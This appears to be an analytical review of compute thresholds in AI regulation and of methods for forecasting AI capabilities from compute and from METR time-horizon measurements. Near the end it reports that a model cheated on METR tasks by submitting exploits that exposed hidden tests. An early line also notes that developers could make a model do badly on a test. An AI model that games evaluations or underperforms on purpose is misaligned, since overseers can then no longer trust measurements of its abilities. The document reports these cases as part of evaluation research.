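Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, so they argue that regulators should use it only to impose light, provisional duties and should base burdensome or final ones on a better measure. They would have regulators use compute to determine who must notify the government and run tests, and then use the test results to determine which safeguards the model needs. Regulators could require some precautions at the compute threshold, such as stronger security during training, but should let the developer drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

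Other fields of law already use thresholds to decide when a closer assessment is needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a platform of that size may be harmless.

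The alternatives are worse at this first stage. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and a developer could design a model to do badly on the chosen test. A developer can also evade a compute threshold by cutting its training compute, but that usually produces a weaker model. Effective compute tracks performance better than training compute does, but a regulator would have to choose a performance measure and obtain a developer's trade secrets to calculate it. Heim and Koessler recommend it for companies' internal use and advise regulators against it. Anthropic's difficulties with measuring its own effective compute suggest that their advice to regulators was right, but that they were too optimistic about how well companies could use it.

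*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, explains why a compute figure should not determine how much risk is acceptable. In other industries, regulators express acceptable risk as a probability of harm. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year. A FLOP threshold specifies neither a probability nor a type of harm, and a model that is safe behind strong safeguards could become dangerous if stolen, even though its training compute is unchanged.

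Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use in the same way, so the three recommend that a company or regulator decide what level of risk is tolerable and use that to help choose capability thresholds, which then guide most decisions about safeguards. Compute is used only to select the models that enter this process. The EU's law roughly follows this scheme, since it requires providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to assess and reduce risks but doesn't prescribe a fixed set of safeguards for all of those models.

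### Which way the number should move

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the best-known critique. She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so any fixed threshold will soon be obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that thresholds miss many improvements that raise performance dramatically without adding to training FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that her paper misdescribes the existing rules and overlooks the modest role of thresholds as an initial filter. Their reply answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of risk, because an initial filter can be less accurate than a final judgment. It is less effective against the objection that thresholds become obsolete, since a filter set at the wrong level lets through the models it was meant to catch.

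The growth rates used earlier show how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Suppose the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP was right when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the threshold would have had to rise to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP two years later to keep pace with them. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it would have had to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to keep marking the same level of ability. These two figures differ by a factor of 225.

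Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level. On that reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But a model that could help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous after a better model comes out. If the law aims to address that risk, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve.

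Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve. Defences may improve too, and regulators may learn that models they once feared are harmless. Lowering the threshold also brings in start-ups and academics, who are less able to bear the burden of compliance, and gives the regulator more companies to oversee. They suggest reviewing the threshold at least every few months. The Commission has kept the same number for more than a year since the duties tied to it began to apply.

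Raising the threshold risks missing the most capable models. Most state-of-the-art models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or less than 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP if Belfield is right that GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A threshold that followed the largest runs, or even one fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> as in the American laws, would have missed most of them. A low threshold covers many models that turn out to be harmless, but it depends much less on whether the best model is also the largest.

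### Loopholes and the end of the pretraining era

Caputo thinks compute thresholds have problems beyond the level at which they are set. During the pretraining paradigm, regulators could concentrate on a few large developers. If ability comes increasingly from sources other than pretraining, more companies can reach the frontier by more routes, and regulators no longer know where to look. He also doubts that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold will remain only a presumption. The EU's AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so it will tend to rely on the one criterion that gives a clear cutoff. Finally, he worries that the Act regulates "models", when the risk may come from systems and agents built around them.

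He recommends more transparency from developers, more expertise in government, and monitoring of other inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms. These inputs are harder to observe than a large training run. A regulator can learn from a cloud provider that a customer is using 10,000 chips for a month, but has no similar way to detect an idea that makes training more efficient.

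Pistillo and Villalobos prefer fixing compute thresholds to replacing them. They describe four ways to make a model more capable while using less of the compute that counts toward a threshold, and propose a correction for each. The Commission's later guidelines adopted some of the same ideas and rejected others.

| Technique | Proposed correction | The Commission's 2025 approach |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Count all of the provider's own fine-tuning |
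| Distillation and other reuse of an existing model | Assume it saved up to ten times the compute | Leave out the compute that trained the original model |
| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | Assume it saved 20 to 76% of the compute | Count the compute behind reused parameters, with no adjustment for savings |
| Extra inference compute | Include it in the calculation | Count inference only where it produces private training data |

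The two approaches differ most on distillation. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. With the tenfold correction, the small model would count as 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and fall under the presumption. Under the guidelines, the developer adds only the compute it used to generate private training data and will probably stay below the threshold. The Commission's rule is easier to apply, since a company may not know how much compute went into a model it bought access to. But it means a developer can train a model close to the frontier without having to notify the Commission, unless the Commission finds the model and designates it.

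The correction for inference has a more basic problem, because the user often decides how long a model reasons and can do so months after release. If a threshold depended on this choice, developers could no longer calculate before training whether a model would exceed it, which was the main attraction of using compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP might deserve the same attention as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>. The sizes of all these corrections are uncertain, though, because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure how much compute each technique saves.

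Heim and Koessler prefer to count pretraining compute alone. They argue that scaling laws were fitted to pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that counting it would force developers to repeat the measurement for every new version. The regulator would instead set the threshold perhaps ten times lower to allow for later improvements. The argument that fine-tuning adds little was sound when they wrote in 2024, but it weakens as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute. California and the EU have both since chosen to count reinforcement learning.

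### How much the case depends on scaling laws

A duty to give notice depends very little on scaling laws. The Commission's hardware method calculates total compute by multiplying the number of chips, their running time and their speed, without using loss. A developer could calculate this total before training starts, and a cloud provider could check it, even if researchers had never found a power law.

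Belfield assumes in his plan for international oversight that scaling laws will continue to hold, but much of his argument is about the hardware that training needs. Frontier training is expensive and takes large data centres and scarce chips, so governments can focus on perhaps five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good in the nuclear trade. These facts make a rule enforceable whether or not loss follows a smooth curve.

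A legal compute threshold is justified only if there is some reason to think that more training compute tends to produce more capable general-purpose models. Expense alone is not enough, since a company could spend the same sum on simulating the weather. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling failed or algorithms improved significantly. A loose correlation is enough for the threshold to work as a filter, whether the scaling exponent is 0.050 or 0.178 and whether a particular ability arrives suddenly or gradually. Developers' behaviour is some evidence of this correlation, since a company that pays for a very large run presumably expects a better model from it.

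Legislators need stronger evidence to choose a specific threshold. To justify 10<sup>25</sup> over 10<sup>24</sup> on the grounds that dangerous abilities begin there, they would have to predict specific abilities from compute, and nobody has shown that this works for dangerous ones. In practice, regulators have set thresholds near the compute used to train existing models. This is defensible for a first filter, but it gives no reason to believe that models below the threshold are safe, and each revision has to start again from the models that exist at the time.

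The revenue tests in California and New York do not rely on scaling laws, and they spare small companies without requiring an estimate of what their models can do. On their own, they would miss a well-funded start-up that trains a dangerous model before it has anything to sell. SB 53's compute threshold still covers such a company, but subjects it to lighter duties.

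## Forecasting when capabilities arrive from compute

Spending trends and scaling laws indicate, at best, how much effective compute developers will have in a given year, or what loss their models will reach. To forecast when a capability will arrive, a forecaster also needs a bridge assumption, which is a rule for how much compute, or how low a loss, corresponds to that capability. A legislature can set a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP without such a rule, because it doesn't have to claim that any particular ability begins there.

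Most of these forecasts concern transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. The forecaster chooses a compute requirement *C*<sub>req</sub> and then calculates when effective compute will reach it. If effective compute starts at *C*<sub>0</sub> and grows by a factor *g* each year, this takes log(*C*<sub>req</sub>/*C*<sub>0</sub>) / log *g* years. The dates below start from GPT-3, which took roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train in 2020.

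| Requirement (FLOP, with 2020 algorithms) | Date at 3.6-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10<sup>32</sup> | 2036 | 2029 |
| 10<sup>36</sup> | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10<sup>41</sup> | 2052 | 2037 |

Both growth rates come from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the best-known of these forecasts. Two leading forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth a year, and later data from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold. Constant growth is a simplification, and a model in which spending levels off gives later dates. The table shows that an error in the requirement shifts the date less when growth is faster. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 10,000, the date moves by about seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster one.

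### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, used biology to link compute to capabilities. The human brain is the only known system with general intelligence, so the computation that went into producing it may indicate how much a developer needs to build a system with general intelligence. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked for comments and explained that she had focused mostly on the structure of the forecast.

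The simplest of her anchors is a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, it does about 10<sup>24</sup> in its first 30 years. The largest, as *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* describes it, counts the computation done by every animal with neurons throughout evolution, which comes to more than 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. Another anchor starts from the information in the human genome. The remaining three assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and multiply three quantities:

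Training compute = FLOP per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of data points

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs before its performance can be judged. It is about a second for guessing the next word, but could be a year or more for running a business. The number of data points grows with the number of parameters, which Cotra modeled as a power law with an exponent of about 0.8. Chinchilla's later result, that data should grow roughly in proportion to parameters, implies that a model of that size needs more data.

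Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second of experience and needs 10<sup>14</sup> data points. Training takes 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP if each data point lasts a second, 10<sup>33</sup> if it lasts about three hours, and 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> if it lasts a year. Changing the length from a second to a year makes the forecast arrival date more than 13 years later if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or more than seven years later if it grows 10.7-fold a year.

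Cotra spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were far too low, according to Epoch AI's summary. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, note that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra combined this distribution with her estimates of growth to get a median date of about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

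Critics objected that the anchors are arbitrary. In a review reproduced in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman objected mainly to the inclusive way the report combined them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that estimates of something nobody understands will have no connection to reality, and that a new method would probably make the calculation irrelevant before the forecast date. Cotra had partly anticipated this. She thought her median could still be useful if transformative AI came by another route, because by the time developers could afford the route whose cost she had estimated, somebody might have taken it or found a cheaper one.

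Alexander defends the averaging by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only if the process that produces the estimates is sound. An economist whose growth forecast gave some weight to the Second Coming and some to help from aliens would not regain trust by showing that the two cancelled out. The evolution anchor has a similar flaw, because more than 90 percent of the computation it counts was done by nematode worms, which had little to do with how humans became intelligent.

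This is a fair criticism of the method. If the middle anchor is the only credible one, the forecast depends on that anchor alone, and including the others makes it look better supported than it is. The wide distribution was still a reasonable way to express ignorance.

Alexander also argues that METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete have ruled out the shortest horizon, since models already handle tasks that take people seconds and are moving through those that take hours. But METR measures the length of task a finished model can do, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model in training must wait for feedback. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next token, which gives feedback at once. If such models can then do hour-long tasks, that is evidence for a short effective horizon and a lower compute requirement, though not decisive evidence, because reinforcement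 learning on longer problems has also contributed.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu, working at Epoch AI, wanted to infer a model's capabilities from its loss. Their premise, borrowed from Alan Turing's imitation game, was that if a skilled judge cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's over a long enough stretch, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. They then used the model's loss to calculate how long a stretch the judge would need to tell the two apart.

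The excess of a model's loss *L* over the irreducible loss *E* comes from the model's own errors. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities of human text and the model's. Each token of human text gives this judge, on average, *L* − *E* nats of evidence that a human wrote it, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The evidence adds up from token to token. To reach a likelihood ratio of *R*, meaning that the text is *R* times as probable if a human wrote it, the judge needs about

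*k* = ln *R* / (*L* − *E*)

tokens. For a ratio of 100, ln *R* is 4.6, and a judge who started at even odds would be 99 percent sure. At an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token, this takes about 46 tokens, or a couple of sentences. At 0.001, it takes about 4,600 tokens, or several pages.

Human judges are less perceptive than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu model this with a slowdown factor. A factor of 50 means that a human judge needs 50 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. They had no measurements of the factor, so they averaged estimates from Epoch AI's staff, whose 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. For the length of text over which a model must pass, the same percentiles were about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. The geometric midpoints are roughly 50 for the slowdown factor and 20,000 tokens for the length of text.

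Chinchilla's formula converts the permitted excess loss into compute. The last two columns apply it with the published constants and with the constants Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted, both at a likelihood ratio of 100.

| Tokens the judge needs | Slowdown | Permitted excess loss | Compute, published constants (FLOP) | Compute, refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 0.1 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
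| 4,600 | 1 | 0.001 | 10<sup>39</sup> | 10<sup>36</sup> |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 10<sup>34</sup> |
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.012 | 10<sup>32</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 20,000 | 290 | 0.067 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |

Varying the slowdown factor alone across the staff's range changes the compute requirement by about eight orders of magnitude with the refitted constants and by between nine and ten with the published ones. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that shifts the forecast date by about eight or nine years. The date is later with a sharper judge because the model has to imitate people more closely to pass.

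Barnett and Besiroglu offer the result as an upper bound, because a model can be good at a task without doing it the way a person would. A Go program can beat every human player and still make moves that an expert would recognise as a machine's. Imitation is one way to reach human performance, so if the estimate of the compute needed for imitation is right, developers need at most that much. If a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves to tell a model from another grandmaster, almost every game would end before then, and the model would presumably play at about grandmaster level.

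The premise is weakest where the judge is slow, because a judge who misses 98 percent of the clues may miss a faulty proof or an invented measurement along with harmless quirks of style. A model can also write a scientific paper that reads like a real one without being able to run the experiment. A judge with unlimited time and any tools, which Barnett and Besiroglu allow, would catch more of these failures. But that judge has a low slowdown factor, which raises the compute requirement. At a factor of 10, the requirement is 10<sup>34</sup> or 10<sup>37</sup> instead of 10<sup>30</sup> or 10<sup>32</sup>. A test that establishes competence more firmly therefore gives a higher upper bound, which rules out less.

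Another problem is that Chinchilla's loss is an average over a broad body of text by writers of every skill level. To conclude that a model matches an expert at research, a forecaster would need a scaling law fitted to expert writing.

The irreducible loss, *E*, causes further trouble because the calculation depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. For an excess of 0.001, the refitted constants lowered the requirement about a thousandfold. The remaining standard error on *E* is thirty times that excess, so a loss measurement could not confirm that a model had reached it. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged in 2023 that both the constants and the form of the law were uncertain, and that the law applied only to Chinchilla's data and type of model. They considered the required length of text an even larger source of uncertainty.

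They defend the method mainly by arguing that people can test it. To measure the slowdown factor, they proposed showing volunteers text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a machine wrote it. They also suggested predicting the compute needed for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with what developers had used. They had run neither test when they published, and called their numbers highly preliminary.

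In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett denied some readers' complaint that Epoch AI was turning an upper bound into a forecast. He said that his own estimate centred on 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He had earlier put a hard upper bound at 10<sup>40</sup> in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which converts the distribution into dates, warns that its output does not represent its authors' overall view.

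*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put growth forecasts from participants in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, into the Direct Approach model. The model still predicted transformative AI by 2070, but the participants themselves gave that less than a 20 percent chance. Since the growth forecasts were their own, they evidently did not accept the model's link from compute to capabilities.

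### From some tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, was less interested in the date of AGI than in how much warning there would be. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. He therefore links compute to capabilities with two estimates, the effective compute needed for full automation and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20 percent.

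If full automation takes 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, crossing a hundredfold gap between the two points takes about two years, a 10,000-fold gap four years and a millionfold gap six. Davidson also modelled AI speeding up AI research, which makes effective compute grow faster inside the gap. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years to cross the gap, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A wider gap gives society more warning but also lets AI start accelerating research sooner, which brings full automation forward. Alexander credits this feedback with moving the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

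Davidson assumes that capability rises continuously with compute and better algorithms. Emergent abilities are a weaker objection to this assumption than to forecasts of a single skill, because his measure is an average over all the tasks in the economy. The size of the gap is harder to defend, because nobody has yet observed either end of it.

Epoch AI built a similar gap into *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the world economy. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at 10 percent until effective compute reaches a starting point *S*, then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale until it reaches 100 percent at *T*:

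Share = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(*C*/*S*) / log(*T*/*S*)

By default, *T* is 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP and *S* works out at about 10<sup>30.5</sup>, so each tenfold increase in compute between them adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Users can set *T* from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>. With the other defaults unchanged, AI with 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP of effective compute can do 78 percent of tasks at the lowest setting, 32 percent at the default and 10 percent at the highest.

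Epoch AI took *T*, one end of this line, from Cotra's report. To place *S*, the other end, it noted predictions that AI could automate a substantial share of tasks within a decade, then calculated how much compute would grow in that time. Neither end comes from a measured relation between compute and work. The method is also partly circular, because an existing opinion about dates helps set the line that is then used to forecast dates.

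The borrowed figure for *T* may also be in the wrong units. Cotra estimated it for 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and Epoch AI describes no adjustment for the difference. If algorithms improved threefold a year between 2020 and 2025, *T* should be about 240 times lower, or roughly 10<sup>34</sup>. At 10.7-fold growth a year, full automation would then arrive more than two years earlier.

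Users can make GATE's investors uncertain about the bridge, so that they consider that automation might level off below 100 percent, but the true curve still reaches 100 percent in every simulation. Epoch AI assumed this to study the economics of a transition to AGI, so GATE can't provide evidence that such a transition will happen. Training may also run into physical limits. Epoch AI cites work suggesting that delays in moving data could severely restrict training runs beyond 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>31</sup> physical FLOP. Even with the largest software gains that GATE allows by default, reaching *T* takes about 10<sup>32.5</sup> physical FLOP, or about 10<sup>30</sup> if developers make up the rest with very heavy use of inference compute.

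According to Epoch AI's announcement of GATE (2025), the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even under conservative assumptions. But the model's default settings have the world immediately spending 20 percent of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Its *Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

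*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson and GATE's developers estimated the compute required for AGI using the same method as Cotra. Davidson's median is about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, close to GATE's default. Because the three forecasts share a method, their agreement does not make the estimate more reliable.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the least formal method of forecasting capabilities from compute. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size would produce AGI and found it "strikingly plausible" that this would happen by 2027.

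The abstract for Aschenbrenner's 2024 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives the growth rates behind his forecast. Compute and algorithmic efficiency each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. At this pace, each extra order of magnitude needed to reach AGI delays it by a year. If it takes six orders of magnitude instead of four, AGI arrives in 2029 instead of 2027, and if it takes eight, in 2031.

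School age is a vivid way to compare models, but it doesn't measure their abilities. GPT-4 could pass exams that few high-school students can pass, yet it failed at long tasks that most students can complete. A scaling law implies that each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the excess loss, but it doesn't imply that each increase adds the same number of years of schooling, or that the abilities a researcher needs lie on the same scale. Aschenbrenner answers doubters by pointing to the record of the trend so far, and says that anyone who keeps being surprised by AI should "just start counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. That record is a good reason to expect further improvement, but it doesn't establish how many orders of magnitude separate GPT-4 from AGI.

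### Growth errors and bridge errors since 2020

Forecasters can check their growth estimates against what has happened since. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data, and Alexander uses his comparison. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become only 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent, or threefold. Raw training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with the 2.8-fold that their forecasts imply. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error. After five years, the error had compounded, and effective compute was about 230 times what they had expected.

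Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI than they had found, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has achieved yet. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised her for giving such variables single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date that informed observers expected in 2026.

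When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander concludes that the forecast was mostly sound and that one bad parameter ruined it. The rerun shows that the growth rates alone could account for a 13-year error. But Alexander judges the corrected date by its agreement with current opinion, and the people who hold that opinion have seen many of the same trends and models. The model's link between compute and capabilities can be properly tested only when AGI arrives, or when effective compute passes the level the model says AGI requires and AGI has not arrived.

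Only the lowest estimates have been tested so far. GPT-4's training took about 20 times the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime, yet it did not transform the economy, so the lifetime anchor fails unless the forecaster adds a large allowance for machines learning less efficiently than people. At growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3, effective compute reaches about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2026, measured with 2020 algorithms. Estimates below 10<sup>29</sup> now look wrong, but the central ones, from 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>36</sup>, remain untested. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, effective compute has already reached about 10<sup>32</sup> and would reach 10<sup>36</sup> in 2028.

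The Direct Approach is even harder to refute, because it gives an upper bound, which is compatible with any earlier arrival. It would fail if a model's writing passed as an expert's over the required length but the model still could not do the expert's work. Aschenbrenner's growth rate of tenfold a year is close to Epoch AI's 10.7-fold, so if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027, the most likely reason is that he was wrong about how compute translates into capabilities.

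Reasoning models make it harder to tell the two kinds of error apart. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that using more compute at inference is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted, since it changed the scaling trends that Cotra relied on. Alexander considers the shift too small to matter in a forecast that spans a dozen orders of magnitude. He has a point about its size. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques substitute for about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is only about a year of growth at recent rates.

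But a forecaster could record that tenfold gain either as growth in effective compute or as a reduction in the compute AGI requires. Misjudging the gain is a growth error under the first choice and a bridge error under the second, though the date is the same either way. Alexander's conclusion that Cotra was wrong about growth and roughly right about the requirement therefore depends partly on counting better methods as growth.

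The largest training runs may not keep growing at their recent pace either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will take up a rapidly rising share of compute capacity, competing with agents for it. Developers can sustain this for a few years at most. After that, the dates in the faster column of the first table become too early, even if the forecaster's bridge is right.

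## Forecasting from measured capability over time

Many forecasters now measure what successive models can do, plot the results against release dates and extend the line, without using compute or loss. Pimpale and colleagues did this in 2025 for hacking and programming tests. The approach has largely replaced loss in forecasts of when capabilities will arrive, and the best-known example is METR's chart of time horizons.

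### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's version with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data files, when the rules have to be inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster takes eight hours. The measurement has five steps:

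1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks METR had no such times and used researchers' estimates.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
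4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is where it crosses 80 percent.
5. METR repeats this for each model and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date.

The curve in step 3 is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, and in practice it is four to six times shorter than *h*. With a *β* of 0.86, for example, a model with a five-hour horizon should succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 94 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of 25-hour tasks.

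The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

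Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95 percent interval: 166 to 240 days). They trust the growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks would raise every model's horizon together. They estimated that if the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in about mid-2029. Their 80 percent interval was only about two years wide, but it did not account for a change in the trend or for differences between their tasks and real work.

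### The revised trend and the end of the task suite

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. The last column below starts from the 12-hour horizon that METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and extends it at each of the revised rates.

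| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | January 2027 |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new results. The choice of starting year changes the date by 13 months, and the method does not determine which year is right. A forecaster who believes that reasoning models began a new era will choose the last row, which is based on the fewest models.

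In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in step 3. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all of them slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The same analysis found that other reasonable choices would also change the results. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, even though it would have performed better. Fewer failures on easy tasks let the procedure fit a steeper curve, which crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowers the figure to about seven hours. The choice of tasks in the suite is the largest source of uncertainty and often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

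These problems are worst for the strongest models, because the suite has few tasks that they fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, METR had human completion times for only five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next obstacle was cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored cheating attempts. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to assess the narrower question of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

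On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, so a trend measured on checkable tasks may overstate progress on other tasks.

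### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

Doublings that look equal on METR's time-horizon chart can differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, then compared it with the time people need. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve relating difficulty to human time predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did.

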